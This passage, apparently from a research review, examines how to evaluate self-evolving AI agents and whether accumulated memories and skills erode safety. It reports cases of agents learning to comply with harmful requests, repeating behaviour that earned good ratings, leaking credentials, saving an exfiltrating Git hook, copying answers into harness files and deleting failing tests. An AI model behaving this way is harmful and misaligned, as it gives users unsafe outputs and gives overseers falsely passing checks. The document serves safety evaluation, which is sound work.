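A score at the end of learning can also hide losses along the way. An agent that learns three new abilities and loses one may finish with a higher total, and the total won't show which update caused the loss. *Process-level evaluation* tracks one ability through every update. In EvoPathBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, an agent goes through five learning episodes. The researchers save its memories and skills before the first episode and after each one, then run read-only copies of all six versions on test episodes. In one type of sequence, all five learning episodes concern the same kind of market. In another, two episodes teach an ability and three unrelated ones follow. In the last, the market's behaviour reverses after three episodes, and the agent has to abandon a rule that used to work.

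Two comparisons help to identify what caused a change in score. Researchers can compare the agent with one that goes through the same episodes but stores nothing. They can also test the same agent with its stored state switched off. If the score doesn't fall when the skills are unavailable, the skills probably didn't cause the gain.

The score of the agent that stored nothing fell between the second and fifth episodes in 23.6 per cent of cases, although it had nothing to forget. Random variation alone can therefore look like forgetting. Agents using SkillOpt declined slightly less often, in 20.8 per cent of cases, but their average loss when they did decline was 5.6, against 3.1 for the agent without storage. A gate that only counted regressions would have rated SkillOpt higher, even though its regressions were larger on average.

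SkillOpt also raised results in familiar markets by 0.76 but lowered them in changed ones by 0.27. No method revised an outdated rule reliably enough for the gain to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same team developed SkillBoost, which had the best results in both familiar and changed markets, so an independent group should repeat that comparison. Trading results are also unusually noisy. A software repair either passes its tests or doesn't, so validation results for a coding agent may predict later performance better than they did here.

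### How a test set wears out

Held-out tasks become less useful once their results influence new drafts. SkillOpt's optimiser learns from the scores of rejected edits, so its next proposals carry some information about the selection tasks, even if no answers are copied. Over a hundred rounds, the edits that survive are the ones that suit these tasks, and the score on them rises faster than the agent's performance on other tasks.

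Copying also happens. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that edits an agent's harness, meaning its prompts, skills, tools and code. To find where the agent went wrong, the system also runs it with the correct answer provided and compares this successful attempt with the failed one. The model that writes the edits therefore sees the answers, and it can copy a failed question and its answer into a harness file. The main performance test wouldn't detect this, because it reruns the same batch of 40 tasks that produced the edit.

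A separate judge model therefore compares every edited file with the failed questions and their answers and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. A score above 0.8 blocks the edit, and so does adding more than five worked examples to a file. The editing model receives the reason and may revise its proposal up to three times. When Jiang and colleagues removed these checks, accuracy on one of their in-house sets of telecommunications questions fell from 86.9 to 80.1 per cent. They tested one model on one benchmark and removed both checks together, so the result doesn't show how much the check for copied answers contributes.

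A check for copied text also misses skills that overfit to a test without copying from it. Suppose a held-out suite fails because an invoice total has too many decimal places, and the agent writes a skill that says to round all amounts to two decimal places. The skill contains no answer from the test, but it will still do harm in a project that handles currencies without decimals. HarnessEvolve partly protects against this by picking the best saved version on a separate validation set after each pass through the training tasks, but it may reuse that set up to twenty times, which can weaken the protection.

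Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a general remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer never sees the held-out tasks or their exact scores. Instead, an algorithm compares each candidate's scores on the training tasks and the held-out tasks. If the two scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out tasks. If they are far apart, the candidate has fitted the training tasks too closely, and the algorithm returns the held-out score with random noise added. Only these noisy answers use up the set's budget, so the set lasts through a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new tasks.

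For an agent, this would mean hiding held-out results from the model that drafts the skills, which would also take away useful feedback. The noise has to be large enough to hide the result on any single task, so the method works much better with several thousand tasks than with the 14 in the Tencent study by Shang and colleagues.

TRUST rescales each difference between the two versions so that one half means no difference. To correct for reused tasks, it then raises the level that a candidate has to beat by $\zeta\beta$, where $\zeta$ is the probability that the next task has already appeared in an earlier test and $\beta$ is an allowance for how much reuse inflates the candidate's results. The correction is zero when every task is new, and it approaches $\beta$ after enough rounds with a small pool, when almost every task has been used before. The guarantee that Gao and colleagues prove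 depends on $\beta$ being large enough, and the developer has to choose its value. SAGE and PACE make no such correction. *SAGE* states that its error control doesn't extend to a whole run with a reused set, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments.

Fresh tasks avoid the problem. ZayxShawn objects that an agent rarely has a supply of new tasks with known answers. That is true of many research benchmarks, but less true of a company where 200 engineers use a coding agent every day. New test failures appear every week, and the agent's fix can be checked against the engineer's accepted one. The company could reserve some of these cases for the gate before the agent learns from them, and retire the oldest as it adds new ones.

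### Small losses that add up

Even an accurate test can let an agent deteriorate over successive updates if the pass mark permits small losses. Drug regulators call this problem *bio-creep*. They may approve a new drug that is not much worse than an existing one. If they compare each later drug only with the one before it, the last may be little better than no treatment. Feng, Emerson and Simon examined the same danger for medical algorithms that receive updates, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021).

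Suppose the coding agent starts with a 90 per cent success rate, and an update passes if it scores no more than two points below the version it replaces. Ten updates that each lose one point will all pass without any statistical error, and the agent will end at 80 per cent. If each update also had to score within two points of the original version, the third would fail. The FDA's comparison with both the original device and the latest version guards against this gradual decline.

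Those two comparisons can still miss a gradual decline. If the agent improves from 70 to 90 per cent and then loses a point with each update, it can fall nearly all the way back to 70 before the comparison with the original stops it. To keep the gains, a developer also needs to compare each candidate with the best version approved so far, preferably on fresh tasks, because part of that version's score came from luck.

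Feng, Emerson and Simon treated approval as a sequence of hypothesis tests and simulated several policies. Accuracy regularly deteriorated under policies that set no limit on errors across the sequence. Two policies that did controlled the deterioration without blocking many useful changes. One limited the number of bad approvals and the other their share, which is close to what TRUST does for agents. The simulations assumed that patients and data sources stay the same over time. An agent's tasks change over time, so an old baseline will gradually become less informative about its current work.

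Some agent gates permit losses of this type. HarnessEvolve accepts an edit if accuracy on each of the two previous batches falls by no more than 2.5 points, which is one task in a batch of 40. It doesn't recheck older batches at that stage, so an agent could lose one old task after another until the validation at the end of the pass. TRUST's tolerance has a similar effect. With a tolerance of one point, twenty updates that each lose slightly less than a point would together lose nearly twenty points, and none of them would count as bad in its formal error rate. This hardly happened in the published experiments, since few accepted updates made the agent worse at all.

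### How large a gain has to be

A developer who permits some change on tasks that already work can demand a large enough gain elsewhere to pay for it. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai and colleagues turn their lower bound on the overall gain into an acceptance rule called Two-Gate. As before, $Z$ is the failure rate, $L$ the gain in the average score from failed tasks, and $\delta$ the permitted average change on the others. Ignoring measurement error, an edit passes if the change on the other tasks stays within $\delta$ and

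$$L > (1 - Z)\,\delta.$$

If the failure rate is 0.30 and the permitted change is 0.02, $L$ must exceed $0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.014$. Because $L$ averages over all tasks, including the 70 per cent that didn't fail, the score on the failed tasks must rise by more than $0.014/0.30$, or about 0.047.

The full rule is harder to meet because it adds a margin for error to every estimate. With 1,000 tasks and 95 per cent confidence, uncertainty about the failure rate alone adds about 0.043, three times the required gain. Reducing that margin to 0.005 takes about 74,000 tasks. The formulas guard against the worst case, so the real error would usually be smaller, but a developer who wants the guarantee has to allow for the full margin.

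The permitted change is also hard to measure, because it counts changes in either direction and random variation produces changes even between two identical agents. On a task that both solve 90 per cent of the time, a single attempt by each will give different results in 18 per cent of cases. On such tasks, a candidate identical to the current version would appear to change results by 0.18, nine times the limit. Reducing this overestimate requires repeated attempts at each task.

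After each adoption, the developer has to collect new reference data. The stored records show which tasks the old agent failed, but the new agent fails different ones, so both $Z$ and the division into failed and successful tasks are out of date. The developer also used these records to help select the new agent, so testing it on them overstates its performance.

The rule also limits how far an agent can improve, because it treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, and an agent that is already good has little left to gain. An agent that scores 0.99 fails 1 per cent of its tasks, so even a perfect candidate could gain only 0.01. With $\delta = 0.02$, the gain on failed tasks would have to exceed $0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0198$, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the full allowance, so a candidate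 can pass if it gains a little and breaks nothing. They prove that in the worst case the number of test runs still grows at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score, so halving that distance at least doubles the minimum.

An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows how much a strict rule can reject. Validation with 48 tasks in each setting approved only two of the 288 outputs from three methods of generating edits. When the researchers later ran the candidates repeatedly on separate tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of each method's outputs appeared to meet the targets for improvement and limited change. One rejected edit raised the success rate on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points. In validation, its estimated contribution was 0.146 against a target of 0.05, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038, below the target.

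An edit that fails such a gate is therefore often unproven rather than bad. A developer with spare computing time could hold back edits that narrowly fail and test them on more tasks. The extra tests need to count towards the error budget or use a method like PACE's that permits continued testing, because repeating an ordinary test until it passes would bring back the 64 per cent problem.

### What zero regressions can prove

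A clean result on a small set is weaker evidence than it appears. If a skill breaks a task with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no breakage in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still consistent with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a regression | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
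| 14 | 19% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The gate in the Tencent study replayed 14 tasks, so a skill that broke nothing there could still break up to about one task in five. That estimate is optimistic because it counts all 14 tasks, and only those the agent had already solved can regress. If it had solved six, the upper limit would be 39 per cent. Replaying each task three times doesn't provide 42 independent trials, because the repeats only show how consistently the agent handles the same 14 tasks.

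The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work. If no test task involves a shared database, a thousand clean results leave the risk of the migration skill as uncertain as before. The formula further assumes a single attempt at the test. In the study of company filings by Ma and colleagues, the skill for combining evidence passed on its third version, after an earlier version had broken an answer in the protected set. A revision made to fix a known failure will tend to pass the set in which that failure appeared. To claim a regression rate below 1 per cent for the revised skill, a developer would need zero failures on about 300 new tasks that the agent already handles, chosen after the revision was final.

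## Whether tests of usefulness detect new dangers

If an agent with a revised skill completed three hundred repair tasks without a failure, that would put an upper limit on the risk that the skill breaks the agent's repairs. It wouldn't show whether the agent has become more likely to print a password or better at breaking into a server, because the repair tasks involve neither.

Accumulated state can make an agent more dangerous in two ways. The agent may start doing harmful things that it could always do but used to refuse or avoid. It may also gain a new ability, for example from a stored script that performs a step of an attack the model couldn't work out alone. Only the second change directly contradicts an inability claim, which is supposed to hold however the agent chooses to behave.

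Usefulness gates test for neither change. The protected set that Ma and colleagues built for company filings includes some cases labelled high-risk, but these are questions that the system might answer wrongly, such as those with conflicting evidence. *FlowEvo* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own executable skills. The system's safety check covers deployment rules, such as bans on certain imports and calls. The system also compares sessions in which the agent used a skill with similar sessions in which it did not, and flags the skill if it persistently lowers the success rate. A script that finds weak passwords could pass both checks, because it could use only permitted calls and raise the success rate on legitimate security work.

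### Lessons from ordinary work

The change in behaviour doesn't require an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. Over three rounds, it gathered strategies from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. They also tried adding a warning that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself.

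| | No strategies | With strategies | With strategies and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

This test used one agent and one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a longer prompt. In either case, a developer who tested refusals with an empty store can't assume the results will hold once the store contains strategies.

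In one case from the same study, selecting for usefulness produced a less safe agent. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for programming problems, and the researchers kept the version that scored best on them. On RedCode-Gen, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The selected workflow looked innocuous. It wrote three solutions and had the model choose one, and the model tended to choose the most detailed. In one case it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing a message.

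Good ratings can mislead an agent in a similar way. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories for this test, so the results show that memories can mislead these models but not how often they do in normal use.

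They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then suddenly became less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A gate based on customer ratings would have promoted that memory.

### The same request without memory

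A rising count of unsafe replies doesn't prove that memory is the cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The count rose whether or not the agent had a memory, because the messages became more numerous and more sensitive as the collapse approached.

The researchers therefore held the requests fixed. They built up the agent's memory from the first 200 interactions, the first 400, and so on, and made each version read-only. They then gave every version the same 40 requests. For each request, the same model with the same settings answered once with the memory and once without. Let $V_{\text{mem}}$ and $V_{0}$ equal 1 if the reply with memory and the reply without it are unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Let $T$ equal 1 if the unsafe content can be traced to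 something the agent retrieved. Memory counts as the cause only if

$$V_{\text{mem}} = 1, \qquad V_{0} = 0, \qquad T = 1.$$

For example, an assistant in a medical practice has stored notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment. Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication, and the assistant includes Patient A's details in its reply. Without memory, the assistant doesn't have those details and answers safely. The details in the unsafe reply match the retrieved notes, so all three conditions hold. If the assistant had also answered unsafely without memory, the researchers would have excluded the case.

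A language model judged which replies were unsafe, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91 per cent of 855 pairs. The third condition gives some protection against the model's errors and against chance differences between two replies. The measure counts only the replies that memory made worse, so it leaves out any unsafe replies that memory prevented, for instance by reminding the agent of a correction. It therefore works well as a list of faults to investigate but doesn't show memory's net effect on safety.

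Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied the test to eight memory designs. Memory caused unsafe replies to 30 to 50 per cent of requests in two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, when the design searched the whole history. The rate often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent when the design kept only recent exchanges. At least one design had failed on each of these requests in a pilot, so the figures exaggerate the risk in normal use. A random sample of ordinary requests gave lower rates with the same upward trend. Shuffling the order of past interactions changed some of the curves but didn't remove the trend, so the main cause was what the memory contained.

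Their second experiment is closer to the coding agent. They placed unique strings in the credential files of OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, then searched the agents' replies, the files they wrote and their tool logs for those strings, so no judge was needed. In each of 20 workflows, the agent had a note stored in an earlier session, such as instructions for running a health check on a service, that could expose the credentials if followed. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. Exposure rose with the amount of surrounding material in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. With GPT-5.4, exposure reached 10 per cent on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on SecLaw, equivalent to two and six of the 20 workflows.

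The health-check note would pass a test of only whether the check ran. It could also pass a security test of the note alone, but that result might no longer hold after a month of harmless additions.

### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

An agent can also carry harm from a bad request into later sessions. In one example from *Practice Makes Unsafe*, a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook that sends the project's local environment file, which often contains passwords, to an outside address. A Git hook is a script that runs automatically during work on a code repository. The agent saves the hook as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs one that sends the file out.

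To study such cases, the researchers ran agents through 25 sequences of 21 tasks, in which blocks of malicious tasks alternated with related ordinary ones. Between tasks, they erased everything except the skill library. The last three tasks in each sequence were ordinary ones in a fresh session, so any new harm there had to come through the library.

A language model also read each new skill and scored its text from 1 to 5. *Content unsafety* measures how dangerous the saved procedure is, and a skill that scores 3 or more counts as unsafe. For those skills, *unsafe generalisation* measures how widely the unsafe step would apply beyond the task that produced it. A skill that sends every new repository's settings to one address would score higher than a skill that sends only one project's settings there. A third score measures how legitimate the step would look to a reviewer.

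All 21 combinations of agent and learning method in the experiments wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the fresh session, and 15 caused harm there. On OpenClaw, SkillOpt wrote unsafe skills with an average scope score of 4.88 out of 5, but the agent never retrieved them in the fresh session and caused no harm. A test of behaviour alone would have passed those skills, though a differently worded request might still have led the agent to retrieve one.

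Scoring the text also misses some dangers. After the agent Codex learned with a method called EvoSkill, it retrieved a skill scored as unsafe (3 or more) in 13.3 per cent of the 75 fresh-session tasks, but it caused harm in at least 25.3 per cent. In at least nine tasks, therefore, it caused harm without retrieving any skill scored as unsafe. Agents that learned no skills caused almost no harm in these sessions, so the most likely explanation is that the scorer underrated the danger of some skills.

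Learning raised success on ordinary tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and success on harmful ones in 17. The agent OpenClaw completed 71 per cent of the ordinary tasks during learning with AutoSkill, more than with any other method. It also completed 65 per cent of the harmful ones, up from 44 per cent without learning. The benchmark doesn't show how much of that rise came from greater willingness and how much from greater skill.

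The study also offers evidence on whether a usefulness test can reduce danger. It introduces a filter called SafeEvolve, in which one model marks the unsafe passages of a new skill and another deletes or narrows them. The filter also retires skills whose use leads to harm. For comparison, a second version runs the same process with only usefulness signals. A third, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repaired skill only if ordinary tasks still work with it. All figures are for the fresh sessions on OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods.

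| Filter | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The usefulness filter removed more than half of the harm on these tasks, so such tests do detect some dangers. But it left most of the unsafe material available, and the agent still retrieved unsafe skills almost as often as before. The gap between 8 and 4 per cent is only about six tasks out of 150, so the retrieval figures are better evidence that a separate safety check makes a difference.

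### The little that is known about dangerous abilities

All three studies measure what agents did, and none separates a new ability from a loss of caution. To measure new abilities directly, researchers would give an agent dangerous tasks with and without its accumulated state, after removing its tendency to refuse. Few researchers have published anything close to this. The two nearest studies use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a system or program to find hidden text.

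*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted 15 challenges three times in each of four conditions, which differed only in how much written guidance it received.

| Guidance | Solved |
|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 35 of 45 |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 37 of 45 |
| Attack templates written by people | 38 of 45 |
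| Both, plus navigation files | 39 of 45 |

The lessons from earlier sessions most resemble accumulated state, and they added two successes. Even the full set added only 8.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −6.8 to +24.6, and a test across all four conditions gave p = 0.71. The agent already solved 78 per cent of attempts without help, which left little room for improvement. Tasks that the agent can't do at all are more relevant to a claim of inability. One such sub-task required recovering a secret from the time a program takes to respond. The agent failed all three attempts without guidance but succeeded twice with the templates and once with the full set, which could reflect a new ability or luck.

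Chacko and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that skills help less when an agent's tools give quick, exact feedback, because the agent can then correct itself. If they are right, a small gain from skills on hacking tasks would be a poor predictor of the gain on dangerous work where feedback is slow or unclear, such as a laboratory procedure.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, let an agent improve itself with no outside help. On 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students, the agent initially succeeded 58 per cent of the time on a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, which cost less than 36 dollars, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to that starting rate. However, that method rewrote the prompt after each failed attempt at a challenge,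 so the gain combines learning with extra tries, and each rewritten prompt was specific to one challenge.

Two other methods produced changes that an agent could keep. In one, the researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at a separate set of challenges, after which it did better on the 36 test challenges. In the other, the model redesigned its own workflow and found a version that succeeded more often on the first attempt. These results are the best available evidence that what an agent keeps from its own practice can increase a dangerous ability. However, they come from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small model by current standards, and fairly easy challenges.

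There is much more evidence of ordinary gains. Chacko and colleagues report that the benchmark SkillsBench found that skills written by people raised success by an average of 16.2 points over 84 tasks. The gains ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered success by an average of 1.3 points. Shang and colleagues also found that one agent's skills helped other models. These results make a rise in dangerous ability plausible, but they can't replace measuring it, because an average gain on office work is weak evidence about a particular attack.

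### How to re-test with the store loaded

A developer who relies on the claim that an agent lacks a dangerous capability can repeat the original tests for that capability with the agent's accumulated memories, skills and updates in place. The procedure below combines parts of these studies, but nobody appears to have published a full trial of it.

1. **Load the whole candidate store.** The tester copies every memory, skill and harness edit that future sessions would load, old and new, into a sandbox and makes the copy read-only. Testing only the new items isn't enough. Chen and colleagues point out that a plausible new skill can complete a harmful ability whose other parts are already installed. One skill might collect files, another compress them and a third upload them.
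2. **Make sure the agent sees the relevant items.** The tester first runs the tasks with normal retrieval and records what the agent loads. Then the tester repeats them with the most relevant items placed directly in the prompt. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the search missed a dangerous skill, as it did with SkillOpt's skills on OpenClaw.
3. **Run the original tasks with and without the store.** The model, tools, time limit and number of attempts have to be the same in both conditions. The tester also has to suppress refusals as the original assessment did, for example through fine-tuning. In the SE-Agent experiment, successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, but the model may have been able to write that code all along. A test that leaves refusals in place can't separate the two explanations.
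4. **Compare the result with a fixed limit.** The limit is the highest success rate that the safety case permits, and the developer sets it before seeing any results. Comparing each store only with the previous one would let the ability grow in small steps.

The number of attempts a tester allows can change which version of an agent ranks higher. Wei and colleagues found that longer training on past successes raised the success rate on a single attempt at the practice challenges but made the agent's attempts more alike. With many attempts per challenge, the more heavily trained model did worse. The realistic number of attempts depends on the target. An attacker can try to crack a stolen file thousands of times, but a login page may lock the account after three failures.

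### Four successes in a hundred runs

Suppose the safety case for the coding agent includes the claim that the agent can break into a test server in at most 5 per cent of attempts. In January, with an empty store, the agent succeeds in none of 100 runs. In June, the tester repeats the same tasks. The agent again succeeds in none of 100 runs without the store, but it succeeds in 4 of 100 with the candidate store loaded.

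One possible rule blocks the store only if the test proves that it increased the success rate. Fisher's exact test is the usual method for such small numbers. If the store made no difference, the four successes could have fallen anywhere among the 200 runs. The chance that all four would fall among the 100 with the store is

$$p = \frac{\binom{100}{4}}{\binom{200}{4}} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197} \approx 0.06.$$

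This is above the customary 0.05, so the rule finds no proof of an increase and lets the store through.

The other rule asks whether the test has shown that the success rate is below the limit. The upper bound $p_U$ is the highest true rate at which four or fewer successes would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{100}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{100-k} = 0.05.$$

The test hasn't ruled out a rate as high as about 8.9 per cent, so the store is not admitted under this rule, even though the observed rate of 4 per cent is under the limit and the true rate may well be lower than 8.9 per cent.

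| Successes in 100 runs with the store, none without | p for an increase | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 10.2% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, the first rule permits four successes and the second permits one. The first rule is also unreliable at the limit. If the agent's true success rate were 5 per cent with the store and zero without it, the store would still pass 44 per cent of the time.

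Requiring proof of an increase also rewards a developer for testing too little. With three runs in each condition, even three successes against none gives p = 0.05, so a rule that requires a value below 0.05 could never block anything. If the decision depends on the upper bound instead, a small test counts against the developer, as it does with FDA's margin for the patient monitor. The same data can therefore support opposite decisions. Chacko and colleagues reasonably conclude that 36,000 tokens of guidance weren't worth using for a gain that might be luck. A safety reviewer would look at the upper end of their interval, which doesn't rule out an increase of nearly 25 points.

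The burden of proof should therefore fall on the developer who wants to keep the inability claim. The developer decides how many runs to pay for and benefits from the promotion, while other people would suffer the break-ins. If an alleged side effect is minor and easy to undo, it makes more sense for whoever alleges it to prove it, because blocking every unproven change would do more harm than the occasional mistake.

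The stricter rule will block some harmless stores. A store with a true success rate of 1 per cent fails the 100-run test about a quarter of the time. With 300 runs, the rule permits eight successes, and the same store fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 4 per cent, it would typically take well over 1,000 runs to show that it is under 5 per cent. These calculations assume that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not.

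A store that fails the test isn't necessarily dangerous. The developer can read the transcripts of the four successes and, if all four used the same stored script, remove it and retest the rest of the store. Or they can drop the inability claim and rely on controls such as blocking network access. Even a 4 per cent success rate matters, because an attacker who can try 50 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

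### Permissions, refusals and confirmations

Dangerous-capability tests are expensive and don't cover everyday lapses such as the exposed credentials. To catch these lapses, Chen and colleagues recommend giving the agent a fixed set of test requests before and after each candidate change. Their survey lists several warning signs that can appear even when a change doesn't lower task success: the agent uses its tools more widely, skips a required confirmation, refuses fewer requests or lets old information override new. The system should then narrow the change, quarantine it or send it for review.

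For the coding agent, such a set might include the following.

| What to compare | Test request | Change that stops the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Repair a test that needs only the local database | The agent connects to a shared database |
| Refusals | Add a hook that sends the environment file to an outside address | The agent used to refuse and now complies |
| Confirmations | Add a missing column to a database that several teams use | The agent used to ask first and now goes ahead |

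The migration skill would probably fail the third test, even though it raises the repair score. Testers should base the results on what the agent did, as recorded in logs and files, because an agent may describe a dangerous plan and never carry it out, or give a harmless summary of a session in which it exposed a password. They should also repeat the requests after later updates and compare the new answers with the original ones.

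The survey also requires a candidate to meet the conditions on its source, scope, privacy and permissions before the system ranks it by usefulness. If the gate instead combined everything into one score, a large gain in repairs could outweigh a skipped confirmation.

One way to preserve the right permissions is to store a label with each memory that records who supplied it and what it may authorise. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, AuthMem-Bench, in which such labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero over 350 pairs of cases. Success on authorised tasks barely changed, at 39.7 per cent without the labels and 40.0 per cent with them.

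Chen and colleagues also want the system to keep its failures, refusals and corrections as evidence for later promotions. Suppose the coding agent has run the migration script successfully on 30 laptops, and an engineer once stopped it from running the script on a shared database. If the system stores only successes, the model that drafts the skill gets 30 cases in favour and none against. If it also keeps the interrupted session, the gate can use that session to test whether the new skill would repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues draw this requirement from studies of harmful lessons, and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it to be a complete defence.

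## When to re-assess, and what it costs

A tester needs about 300 runs with the store loaded to show reliably that a harmless store keeps the coding agent's break-in rate under 5 per cent. Two hundred engineers produce 200 drafts a day, so testing after every draft would take 60,000 runs a day. The developer therefore has to choose which events justify a new assessment, and accept that the agent will sometimes change without one.

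### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Every write to the store | Changes outside the store, such as wider access to databases |
| A fixed interval, such as a month | Harm between two dates |
| A number of new items, such as fifty | A single dangerous item, or an edit to an existing one |
| A new kind of tool or permission | Harmful uses of the tools the agent already has |
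| A measured shift in behaviour | Abilities that ordinary work doesn't call for |
| An incident | Damage that nobody has noticed |

Re-testing after every write can miss new risks, because an agent can become more dangerous while its store stays the same. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary software, lists redesigned screens, new permission prompts and altered tool interfaces among the changes that developers have to track after release. If an administrator takes the coding agent out of its sandbox and gives it access to a shared database, the migration skill becomes dangerous without any change to the store.

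Assessments scheduled at a fixed interval happen even if nobody notices a change. However, the company's engineers produce about 1,000 drafts a week, and a harmful one can do damage long before the next assessment. Assessing after a set number of new items keeps pace with the growth of the store, but a note about code formatting counts as much as a script for cracking passwords. The count also does not include merged and rewritten entries, which can change the agent's behaviour without increasing the total.

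Software can detect a new permission reliably and with little computation by comparing two lists. The skill that deletes failing tests needs no new permission, so this check would not trigger a re-assessment. A monitor of the agent's behaviour might catch the skill by counting deleted test files per session. But if the agent had stored an attack script that no repair task uses, such counts would not change until someone asked for an attack.

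Re-assessing only after an incident takes no work until one happens, and the assessment can then concentrate on a known fault. But an incident is a poor choice as the only trigger, because by then somebody has already been harmed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, lists incidents as one trigger among several, along with model updates, new tools, new users and changes in what the machine may do. The developer first works out what each safety-relevant change could affect. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

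New permissions and incidents should prompt an immediate assessment of an agent with accumulated state, because they are easy to recognise and often serious. A limit on additions and a maximum time between assessments can then cover changes that nobody recognised as important.

### Janus and the direction of change

A more selective trigger looks at how the content of the memory is changing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, describe Janus, a program that decides whether each update to an agent's memory takes effect. After every task, the agent's usual method for writing memories proposes a candidate, $\widehat{M}_t$, to replace the current memory, $M_{t-1}$. An encoder $\phi$ turns each version into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. Subtracting one list from the other gives the direction of the update, and Janus keeps a running average of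 recent directions:

$$z_t = \phi(\widehat{M}_t) - \phi(M_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) z_t.$$

With the default $\beta = 0.9$, each new update contributes a tenth of the average. Janus then calculates the cosine of the angle between the new update and the earlier average. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Janus compares the two memories only if

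$$\cos(z_t, m_{t-1}) < \tau,$$

where the default threshold $\tau$ is 0. An update that partly reverses the recent trend therefore gets a test, and every other update takes effect without one.

Janus compares two versions of the memory by having the agent attempt up to 25 earlier tasks with each, and it keeps the version with the higher score. Twelve of the tasks represent the range seen so far, eight are tasks on which a previous choice of memory changed the result, and five have arrived since the last comparison.

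In one example, the agent had solved a problem about three consecutive whole numbers, and the candidate memory added the rule that their product is always divisible by 6. The rule is correct, but the score fell from 11 to 8 correct answers out of 15 (73.3 to 53.3 per cent), so Janus rejected the update. Chen, Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to the rule being too narrow. But the difference was only three answers, and the model answered with some randomness, so the rule may have been harmless.

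The overall results are stronger. The researchers added Janus to two existing ways of writing memories and tested each with two models on six sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy on separate test questions rose in all 24 combinations, and the average gain for each model and method was between 2.7 and 4.6 points. They also compared different times for running the test, using the model Qwen3-8B and one of the two methods on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

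| When the system compares memories | GPQA accuracy | Share of updates tested | HumanEval accuracy | Share of updates tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.4% | 0% | 93.2% | 0% |
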